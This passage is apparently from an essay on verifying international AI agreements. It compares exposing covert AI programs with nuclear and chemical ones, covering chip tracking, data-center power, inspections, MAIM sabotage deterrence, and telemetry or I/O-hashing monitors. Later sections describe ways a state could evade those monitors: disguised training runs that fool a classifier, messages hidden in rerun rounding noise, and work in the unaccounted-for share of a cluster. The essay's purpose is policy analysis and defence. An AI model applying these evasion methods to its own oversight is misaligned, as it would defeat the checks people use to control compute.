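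Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. The line is less clear than they suggest, since France separates plutonium when it reprocesses spent fuel for its civilian reactors. Still, few countries have reprocessing plants, and a new one would raise questions about its purpose. For AI, Klyman and Piliero write, "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". A model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin.

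In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI between missile silos and fermenters, two older cases that the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have compared. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A cluster of thousands of AI chips is a bit like a silo from the outside because it needs a lot of power and cooling, but it is more like a fermenter on the inside because the same chips can serve commercial products, lawful research, intelligence analysis and military programs.

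Daley also explains how rising efficiency could weaken a treaty that requires states to declare training runs above a certain number of FLOP. If algorithms improve, a run below that threshold could produce the capability that worried the negotiators. Developers can also make a model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone can download many models that are only one generation behind the frontier, so a covert program could start from one of those.

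### Arnold's observability problem

Arnold develops the argument furthest in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In that earlier paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that the United States and China deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. To do this, each country must know roughly how far the other has got, and Arnold thinks both would often be wrong. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a powerful new model design and act too late.

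Governments could misjudge another country's progress in AI because they would watch what is easiest to count, namely chips, compute and data centers. These may be poor proxies for progress. Arnold says that new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. The essay's main example is R1, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek that surprised American officials in January 2025. A country with a modest data center could therefore be ahead of one with an enormous data center. Arnold would still track hardware, talent and energy, but doubts that even a complete list of indicators would be enough.

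A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and put it to use before foreign analysts had a clear picture of it. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's extreme scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. But even several months could be too short a time to detect a breakthrough, because outsiders generally needed years to get convincing evidence of the secret nuclear programs.

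A government that saw worrying but ambiguous signs would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking. Waiting could mean permanent defeat if its fears were correct, while attacking could start a needless war if they were mistaken. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, which would give both a motive to strike first. The nuclear record offers some support for this worry. Panda and McKeon observe that governments find it harder to dismiss worst-case scenarios as the stakes rise, and that fear of a Soviet first strike never fully disappeared from American planning.

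Covert AI development is also hard to expose because intelligence services would have to follow many developers. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and a few more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. China may have the easier task for now because security at the American laboratories is lax. Chinese firms release many of their models openly, which gives foreigners some view of their progress, but they also have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions, so American spies would find them hard to penetrate.

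Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralized. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist and might arrive only after the crucial advances. More than a year later, in September 2026, Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* called the science of AI verification "nascent" and said that nobody yet knew what was technically possible.

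Finally, spying on a rival's AI work can provoke the rival. An agent who can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the victim cannot tell monitoring from theft. The victim would respond with more secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps with false information that made its program look less advanced. Arnold recalls that botched spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalations even during the Cold War, when the superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage.

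Daley finds a similar trap in formal inspections. Records of chip use that show compliance could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, or how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state that worries about this will hand over less data. Its rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which worries the first state more. Better analytical tools can worsen the problem because they extract more secrets from the same records.

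Arnold's essay describes an open race in which neither country has promised to stop and no inspector has a right to visit. A treaty could give inspectors access, protect satellites from interference, and reduce the number of laboratories doing frontier work. It would help less with the problems of poor proxies and sudden progress.

### Red lines that nobody can monitor

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) criticizes the same deterrence proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It starts from the conditions that any red line has to meet. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is.

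One example of such a line, from Hendrycks, is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that a rival who waited for this would be reacting about as late as possible. AI systems that write software on their own would be acceptable, yet they could be a short step from producing, say, a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. To catch that step, a rival would need to monitor with a precision and speed that MIRI considers practically unattainable.

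Developers can also easily cross the line gradually. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes many small steps, none of them large enough to justify a response. Each generation of AI systems speeds up its developers' research a little more, so there is no clear month in which research becomes automated. In Leicht and Singer's account of 2026, researchers found that their models helped them build better ones faster and faster, and some saw the beginnings of self-improvement while others did not.

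Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make automated research possible, creates other difficulties. Training a model to be excellent at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a specific task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Further training or new tools can also make a finished model considerably more capable. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, relying partly on what spies heard from developers who were unsure themselves.

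Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it would need inspections to detect.

MIRI proposes drawing the red line at activities that are easier to monitor, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. This would stop dangerous work long before anyone had to judge a model's capabilities, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. MIRI therefore accepts that outsiders could not understand advanced AI work well enough to police it, but not that the physical equipment would be hard to find.

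### What would have to be true together

Three of the five premises are about hiding the work: the lack of a traceable material, the ordinary-looking buildings and the shrinking number of chips. They support the conclusion only in combination. A state would have to obtain enough chips without leaving a record, house and power them without attracting attention, and need few enough of them for both to be feasible. If the forbidden project required a hundred thousand chips, analysts could look for the power lines, even though chips are not radioactive. None of the premises is about people, although defectors and spies exposed several of the older programs. The argument therefore depends on AI researchers being no more likely to talk than nuclear engineers or weapons chemists.

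Searchers would find it harder to interpret what they find because AI development involves no test explosion, the chips have many uses, and there is no clear red line. How much this matters depends on the treaty. If a treaty banned all large clusters of AI chips, finding one would prove a violation. The difficulty is serious only if plenty of lawful AI work continues, the rules depend on what the chips are computing or what the resulting model can do, and inspectors can't tell from records or tests whether those rules were broken.

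Rising efficiency belongs partly in each group. Daley distinguishes a secret cluster, which is a problem of detection, from a training run split among several companies or countries, which is a problem of accounting and attribution. A permitted run that produces a more capable model than the treaty's drafters expected fits neither description, since nobody has hidden anything and the limit is out of date.

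Covert AI development could be harder to expose than a covert nuclear program even if AI sites were easier to spot. In a hypothetical example, if searchers had an 80% chance of noticing a secret data center but only a 30% chance of then establishing its purpose in time, they would have a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) of exposing the program. If they had a 50% chance of noticing a secret centrifuge plant and a 90% chance of then recognizing its purpose, they would have a 45% chance of exposing that program.

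The argument mostly compares AI with nuclear weapons, and it is weaker when applied to chemical ones. Chemical plants and precursors can also pass as civilian, and developing a new agent involves no test explosion that outsiders could detect. The case that AI is harder to expose than a chemical program therefore has to rest mainly on the remaining differences: chips leave no residue for inspectors to sample, the required equipment keeps shrinking, and the decisive advance might come within months.

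## The case that AI is no harder to expose

Researchers who think other states could expose a covert AI program point mainly to its size. A government might put a few hundred chips in an ordinary building without anyone noticing, but the most capable models come from some of the largest industrial sites ever built. The case has four premises:

1. A handful of companies make AI chips, so states can track the chips from the factory.
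2. Frontier development uses as much electricity as a city.
3. It takes a large staff, and some of those people will talk.
4. A project small enough to hide is too small to compete.

People use these premises to support either the weak claim that a covert AI program would be no harder to expose than a covert nuclear one, or the strong claim that it would be easier. The weak claim requires only that the size of the work make up for the lack of radioactive traces and test explosions, while the strong claim requires it to more than make up for that lack.

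### Chips, power and people

The chip industry has several bottlenecks besides TSMC and ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory to processor. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible because it would have to be so large and complex. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. By contrast, Iraq could build its enrichment machines from ordinary industrial goods in the 1980s. But these bottlenecks mainly limit the production of new chips, and a state could use chips it already owns.

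The second premise is clearly true of the biggest projects. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and a few thousand workers will take about two years to build it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project that pooled a country's resources could need about 7.4 gigawatts. A small centrifuge plant uses a tiny fraction of that, which is one reason Iran could put one inside a mountain.

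But a covert project could be much smaller than Abilene. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate at least that much, so a state might be able to power such a site without using the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody were hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to hide them, though they think sites at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

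MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Inspectors could interview many of them, and governments could protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, leaks and interviews as highly feasible ways of looking for secret AI work, and think states could have these methods in place within a year.

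Older programs only partly support this premise. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological program and the Novichok agents, but only after 16 and 20 years respectively. Forbidden AI projects also may not all need a large staff or site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that AI research looks harder to detect than its historical analogues, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. A team looking for better algorithms could therefore be much less visible than a company training and running a frontier model.

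### Too small to compete

The fourth premise is meant to address sites that searchers would miss. If a hidden project cannot catch up with the leaders, other states can tolerate a small chance that one exists. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes this view in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He argues that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects.

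That argument works for the deal the group proposes, under which declared projects continue to advance at a controlled speed. It works less well for a halt, because if everyone else has stopped, even slow progress could eventually put a covert project ahead.

The MIRI draft is a halt, so it sets much stricter limits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. If the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size would need

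10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the banned level. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would get there in about three days. So a site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find would be negligible in a race among giants but a serious violation of a halt. Better algorithms would let a cheater do more with either cluster.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

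Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea that AI projects are visible and apply it to a world without a treaty. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, starts from the fear that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage its project, through means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this dynamic may soon exist anyway and that governments should try to stabilize it. They say they are not calling for attacks.

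Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily detect undeclared data centers, and they consider underground ones impractical. They expect spies to supply much of the information that each side would need about the other's projects. Companies' poor security makes such spying easier. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security.

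But leaks from today's companies are poor evidence of how well a government could guard a secret project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage needs an intermediate level of security, strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch progress and interfere. A state that decided to cheat would have strong reason to tighten its security beyond that level.

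In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to Arnold, Rehman, MIRI and other critics. They agree with Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, whether or not anyone adopted their proposal. They conclude that it is better to agree on graduated responses, discuss where the limits lie, and build up inspections.

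Hendrycks and Khoja reject MIRI's objection that fully automated AI research would leave rivals too little time to react. They answer that most projections put the interval before superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. They also argue that a red line can be imprecise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state would reveal a good deal about its intentions if it fortified its projects and refused all transparency.

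Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence better than they defend visibility. They show that ignorance would be dangerous under other policies too, but not that Arnold is wrong about how little governments would know. Their most useful point about exposure is that sabotage requires less evidence than a treaty does. They compare sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program rather than to nuclear retaliation. A government that is privately convinced can act without proving its case to anyone or revealing its sources, but it might attack by mistake, as Arnold stressed.

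Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal versions of their scheme need no new treaty, while more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They mention devices that confirm chips' locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. The more stable versions therefore depend on some of the same tools as a treaty would.

### Baker's conditions

Baker makes the most careful argument for the weak claim, in a review of nuclear verification that ends with lessons for AI. Baker lists the main obstacles that AI inspections would face and asks, for each one, whether some nuclear verification system worked despite a similar or greater obstacle.

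One obstacle to inspections is that chip owners would worry that inspectors might steal data or software. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under New START, technicians put soft covers over the warheads on a missile so that foreign inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centers would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less, provided the rules covered only work that used enormous amounts of compute. Governments might balk at inspections because they have never accepted anything similar for AI. The IAEA overcame that kind of reluctance gradually. It inspected only research reactors at first and later all declared nuclear facilities, long before the Additional Protocol.

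Baker concludes that, "with certain preparations", the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to ones that states had managed in nuclear arms control. The conclusion covers only the training of models on thousands of specialized chips, and it fails if developers can do the same work on consumer hardware. Baker calls the preparations "tall orders". Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways of checking what chips have been doing while protecting private data. States would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers that they could expand quickly if the political will appeared.

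Most of this concerns whether states would accept inspections, not whether inspectors would find a hidden site. Baker addresses hidden sites in an appendix that sketches a system for tracking every advanced AI chip. The system would have at least two checks on each way of getting chips to a secret location, at least two more on storing or using them there, and human sources as a further layer. Baker tentatively considers such a system highly reliable. But it may be weaker than its number of layers suggests, because a state that kept inspectors out could defeat several at once.

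Baker acknowledges that, without anything like the IAEA's particle samples, AI inspectors might have to judge compliance from source code, chips or the models themselves, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do. But the supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated than the supply of uranium and nuclear equipment.

### No harder, or easier?

Baker accepts the weak claim under these conditions. Scher and colleagues take a similar position. They say verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development needs thousands of them, but they do not say whether it is easier or harder than nuclear inspection.

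It is hard to find anyone who defends the strong claim in full. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest when they say that undeclared data centers would be easy to spot, but they do not say that AI programs would be easier to expose than nuclear ones. Other optimistic statements make a different comparison. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), for example, calls compute "detectable" because it is easier to monitor than data and algorithms. That is a good reason to build an AI treaty around chips, but it does not show that chips are easier to find than centrifuges.

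The optimistic view mainly concerns frontier-scale work by large states, and several versions assume a treaty that gives inspectors generous access. The MIRI draft would at first give them ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images to help find secret data centers, but warn that these methods would work poorly against sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden and have strong operational security.

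Assuming good access for AI inspectors can make the comparison unfair. A covert AI program under an ideal treaty might well be easier to expose than Iraq's nuclear program was under the weak safeguards of the 1980s, but most of the difference would come from the treaty. A fairer comparison would give both sets of inspectors the same rights, or assume that both programs could be monitored only by satellites and spies.

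For now, verification is easier for AI than for nuclear disarmament in one respect. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, whereas a nuclear power could already have enough undeclared plutonium for hundreds of bombs. They warn that governments may start building secret AI sites as they recognize what is at stake.

The claim that covert AI development is no harder to expose is more plausible when the comparison is with chemical weapons. A frontier AI site needs tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers and as much electricity as a city, while a nerve-agent plant needs neither. Searchers would therefore probably notice a covert AI site sooner, though they might find it harder to prove what the site was for.

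## The view that the hard part is telling forbidden work from permitted work

Some writers accept that a large data center is easy to see, but think the real difficulty is that outsiders cannot see what it is computing. The same AI chips can do permitted or forbidden work without any visible change, so a state that wanted to cheat might be able to run its forbidden program in a lawful data center instead of a secret one.

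Governments faced the same difficulty with nuclear technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) quotes a senior American official who argued in 1967 that the United States could often locate nuclear facilities on its own, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". For that reason, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, relied on IAEA inspections. Inspections would work for AI only if inspectors could tell what the chips were doing and states agreed to let them look.

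### Two scales for dual-use technology

Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit only some of it. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference by rating each technology on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It is high when the two versions look different, states develop and deploy them differently, and converting one into the other takes a long time. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is lower.

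Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much damage an inspector could do by spying. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or car industry, but one at a shipyard might learn about warships and merchant vessels that the treaty does not cover.

Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its forbidden uses are hard to tell from permitted ones. States then need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They rated 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period to get 29 cases, and placed five cases in the dead zone. Only one of them, biological weapons, produced a treaty, and that treaty has no inspection system.

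A technology's position on the scales can also change. In the mid-1960s the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted it inspected because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centers, so the Americans dropped their demand for inspections and the two sides reached a deal. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, as spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

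The table gives some of Vaynman and Volpe's ratings. The last row is their forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies.

| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | Military use | Civilian use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Easy | Narrow | Narrow | Agreements with various checks |
| Nuclear | Hard | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
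| Chemical | Hard | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological since 1953 | Hard | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without inspections |
| AI | Hard | Wide | Wide | No workable limits expected |

Vaynman and Volpe give nuclear, chemical and AI technology the same rating for distinguishability. If they are right, AI is unusual mainly because an inspection would reveal so much other information, and much less because forbidden work resembles permitted work.

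Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same ratings on both scales, yet the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty did not, so something besides the ratings must have made the difference. Their forecast for AI also concerns the line between military and civilian systems, which they expect to be buried in source code. An agreement to limit frontier AI might draw a different line, for example by banning all very large training runs. Inspectors would then have to tell training from other kinds of computing, which is a more physical question than whether a run has a military or civilian purpose.

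For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with them instead of what they possess. This avoids inspections, but other states can respond only after the harm has happened. It is a poor fit for people who fear that the first serious violation could leave no chance to respond.

### What openness costs

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the underlying problem formally. One state could arm secretly, and its rival offers it a better deal in return for not arming. A deal can work only if monitoring is likely enough to expose cheating but does not reveal so much that the rival could use the information to win a war or an arms race.

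For a deal without inspections, and ignoring the discount on future payoffs, their condition for the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses if caught. *G* is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The model assumes success becomes public at once.

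Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If *G* is 60, the rival needs at least a 44% chance of detecting the effort in each period. If *G* is 100, it needs 89%, and if *G* is above 110, even certain detection is not enough. A state that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would have a very large *G*, so an AI agreement might need better monitoring than most arms treaties have had. Inspections can raise τ but may violate the second requirement.

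Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspectors. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though, by Coe and Vaynman's account, it had nothing forbidden to hide. It feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because its secrecy about lawful things looked like secrecy about forbidden ones, the obstruction kept suspicion alive and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

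The trade-off makes agreements rare, but states sometimes accept close inspection by a rival. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that they are more willing to take the risk when a change of leadership or social unrest has made the future uncertain.

Daley applies the trade-off to an AI agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size on covered chips, and failing to declare one would be a violation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat would compare a limited set of these records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would give warning without capping either country's capabilities.

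Daley's central claim about verification problems in AI is that "an improvement in one can worsen another". Fuller records expose more secrets, but blurring them leaves doubts that domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand fuller records. Daley adds that a country expecting a permanent lead would have little reason to join the treaty.

This is an argument about incentives, and Daley does not measure how strong the loop would be. The argument's strength depends on how hard it is to verify compliance without exposing the secrets. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have had decades to work out ways of doing that.

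### A pesticide plant and an enrichment plant

Many pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents. A pesticide plant may use similar reactors and some of the same precursors as a nerve agent plant, and the safety equipment that once suggested a weapons plant is now common in civilian ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore regulates particular chemicals rather than the ability to make weapons. It lists these chemicals in three schedules, according to their danger and their civilian usefulness. States declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and inspectors visit some of them each year.

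Inspectors tour the chemical plant, compare its records with its stocks and, where the rules allow, take samples. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that they also have the right to interview staff. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets. A plant can cover sensitive equipment, and the inspectors' instruments can run in a restricted mode that shows only whether a listed chemical is present. The inspectors therefore learn little about the company's other products.

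Inspectors cannot guarantee that a plant making pesticide today will still be making it next month. If a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention seriously suspects another of cheating, it can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. It may have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a determined government.

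An enrichment plant is easier to audit because enrichment does not use up uranium-235. Suppose an operator feeds in 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 71 kg of uranium-235. If the plant makes reactor fuel enriched to 4% and leaves waste at 0.3%, the fuel should contain about 44 kg of the isotope and the waste about 27 kg. If the operator diverted one significant quantity, 25 kg, more than a third of the uranium-235 would be missing from the accounts.

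The accounts would still balance if the operator secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it and removed the product. Inspectors therefore also swab surfaces and make short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls, under rules that protect the machines' design. On an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to almost 84%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. The inspectors could establish what the plant had produced but could not determine from this what Iran meant to do with it.

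### What inspectors could tell inside a data center

Training a forbidden model leaves no telltale residue on a chip, but inspectors could still compare the number of operations a cluster can perform in a month with the total for its declared jobs. The two figures should roughly match. Inspectors would also need to know that the declarations were true.

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They assumed rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI. Researchers have since produced several of the missing pieces, mostly as designs or small demonstrations.

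Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the most direct test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second during 1,404 runs of training, ordinary AI use and unrelated computing, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They taught a classifier to recognize training using only these readings, not the model or its data. It was right 98.2% of the time.

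The classifier works because training requires extra computation that leaves a physical trace. To answer a user, a chip passes text through the model once. To train the model on the same text, the chip must also work backward through the model to adjust it, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. An operator can slow this work down or mix it with other jobs, but cannot train a model without doing it.

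Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, retraining it after each round. It usually detected training hidden by disguises it had never seen. It did worst against disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version, detecting between 43% and 87% of them. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several chips together, a result that matters more because frontier training always uses several chips.

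The largest of these tests used eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, it would flag about 300 chips in a lawful cluster of 10,000. Inspectors could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips training together for weeks, though one unusual lawful job might also set off thousands of alarms. Most importantly, the method depends on accurate readings. A state that owns the chips could report false ones unless tamper-resistant hardware prevented it, and Rahman and Tajdari leave that hardware for others to build.

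Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between the cluster and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic, producing short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the underlying data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and later select some at random. The operator would then have to provide the matching original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the declared job to see if it gave the same result.

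Random selection makes this affordable. If an operator has falsified a fraction *p* of the records, *n* random challenges will hit at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing the fraud, however many records there are. But nobody has built the device yet. It is meant to stop the results of forbidden computing from leaving the cluster unnoticed, not to prevent the computing itself, so guards would still have to make sure nobody walked out with a storage drive. Cankaya and colleagues also leave open how to judge whether a truthfully declared job is allowed.

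Even an honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that a cheat could use this noise to hide messages or extra work, then blame the mismatches on rounding. It proposes a way to make reruns of inference, the running of a finished model, match exactly.

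Chips could also provide evidence of their own use, since some have a sealed area that can sign a statement about what ran inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this works better for checking a single chip than for proving something about a whole frontier training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that within two or three years, AI companies could prove which model produced a given answer if a regulator required it. Mathematical proofs are also improving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts the time it takes to prove that a model produced an answer from minutes to milliseconds, but the method does not cover training. Peigné (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argues that a developer could prove facts about a frontier training run without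 revealing anything else about it.

The Alignment Forum essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that inspectors would need these tools to do at least one of three things before they could be confident of slowing training substantially: account for more than 95% of a cluster's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or rerun its outputs precisely enough to cut hidden communication below 0.01% of capacity. Its author knew of no prototype that could do any of these.

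Even 95% leaves a good deal of room at a large site. In a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in

10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10³ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about two months. Nuclear accountants have the same trouble with large plutonium stocks, where a small percentage error can cover many bombs.

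Scher and colleagues would make forbidden training easier to tell from permitted use by having inspectors limit the speed of the links between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates constantly, while a model that answers users mostly sends out text. Slower links could therefore make large-scale training impractical without disrupting ordinary use. Inspectors would then have to check the wiring as well as the software.

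All of these methods need the operator's cooperation. Harack and colleagues call observation from outside "of limited use" for learning what a data center computes. A spy or defector might supply this information with a stolen training log, much as stolen photographs did for the reactor at Al Kibar.

### When fungible chips help a cheat

A state's ability to pass off forbidden AI work as permitted work depends first on whether it has declared the site. If a treaty requires states to declare every large computing cluster, an undeclared one is a violation whatever it computes. Investigators still have to find the cluster and show that it holds AI chips, but they do not have to identify what it is running.

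At a declared site, chips that can do both permitted and forbidden work help a cheat if inspectors cannot get in or cannot tell what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors with full access could prevent violations. They describe a system with continuous physical access, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared jobs. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and, in the worst case, shut down the whole site, which needs no new science. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before the control of declared ones.

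They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. A government worried about its military secrets, like the arming state in Coe and Vaynman's model, might refuse such full access. The fallback of shutting down chips would also harm the economy. A government might agree to switch off its largest training clusters but would be very unlikely to switch off the chips that run its hospitals and banks. The more AI an economy uses, the more its government will want inspectors to tell permitted work from forbidden work rather than stop both.

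What a treaty bans affects how much inspectors need to see. Under the INF Treaty, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet missile factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, so they did not need to know everything the factory made. A ban on large training runs might allow similarly crude checks on power and network traffic, but such checks are getting harder. Developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the best, and a chip does the same computation whether an answer is for a customer or for training.

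If a treaty allowed some large training runs and banned others, inspectors would have to examine the content of the runs, because power readings cannot show whether a model is learning to design medicines or toxins. A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be even harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having an AI system read a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would have to make sure that it saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Daley's worry applies most strongly here, because the evidence of a violation and the laboratory's most valuable secrets are in the same files.

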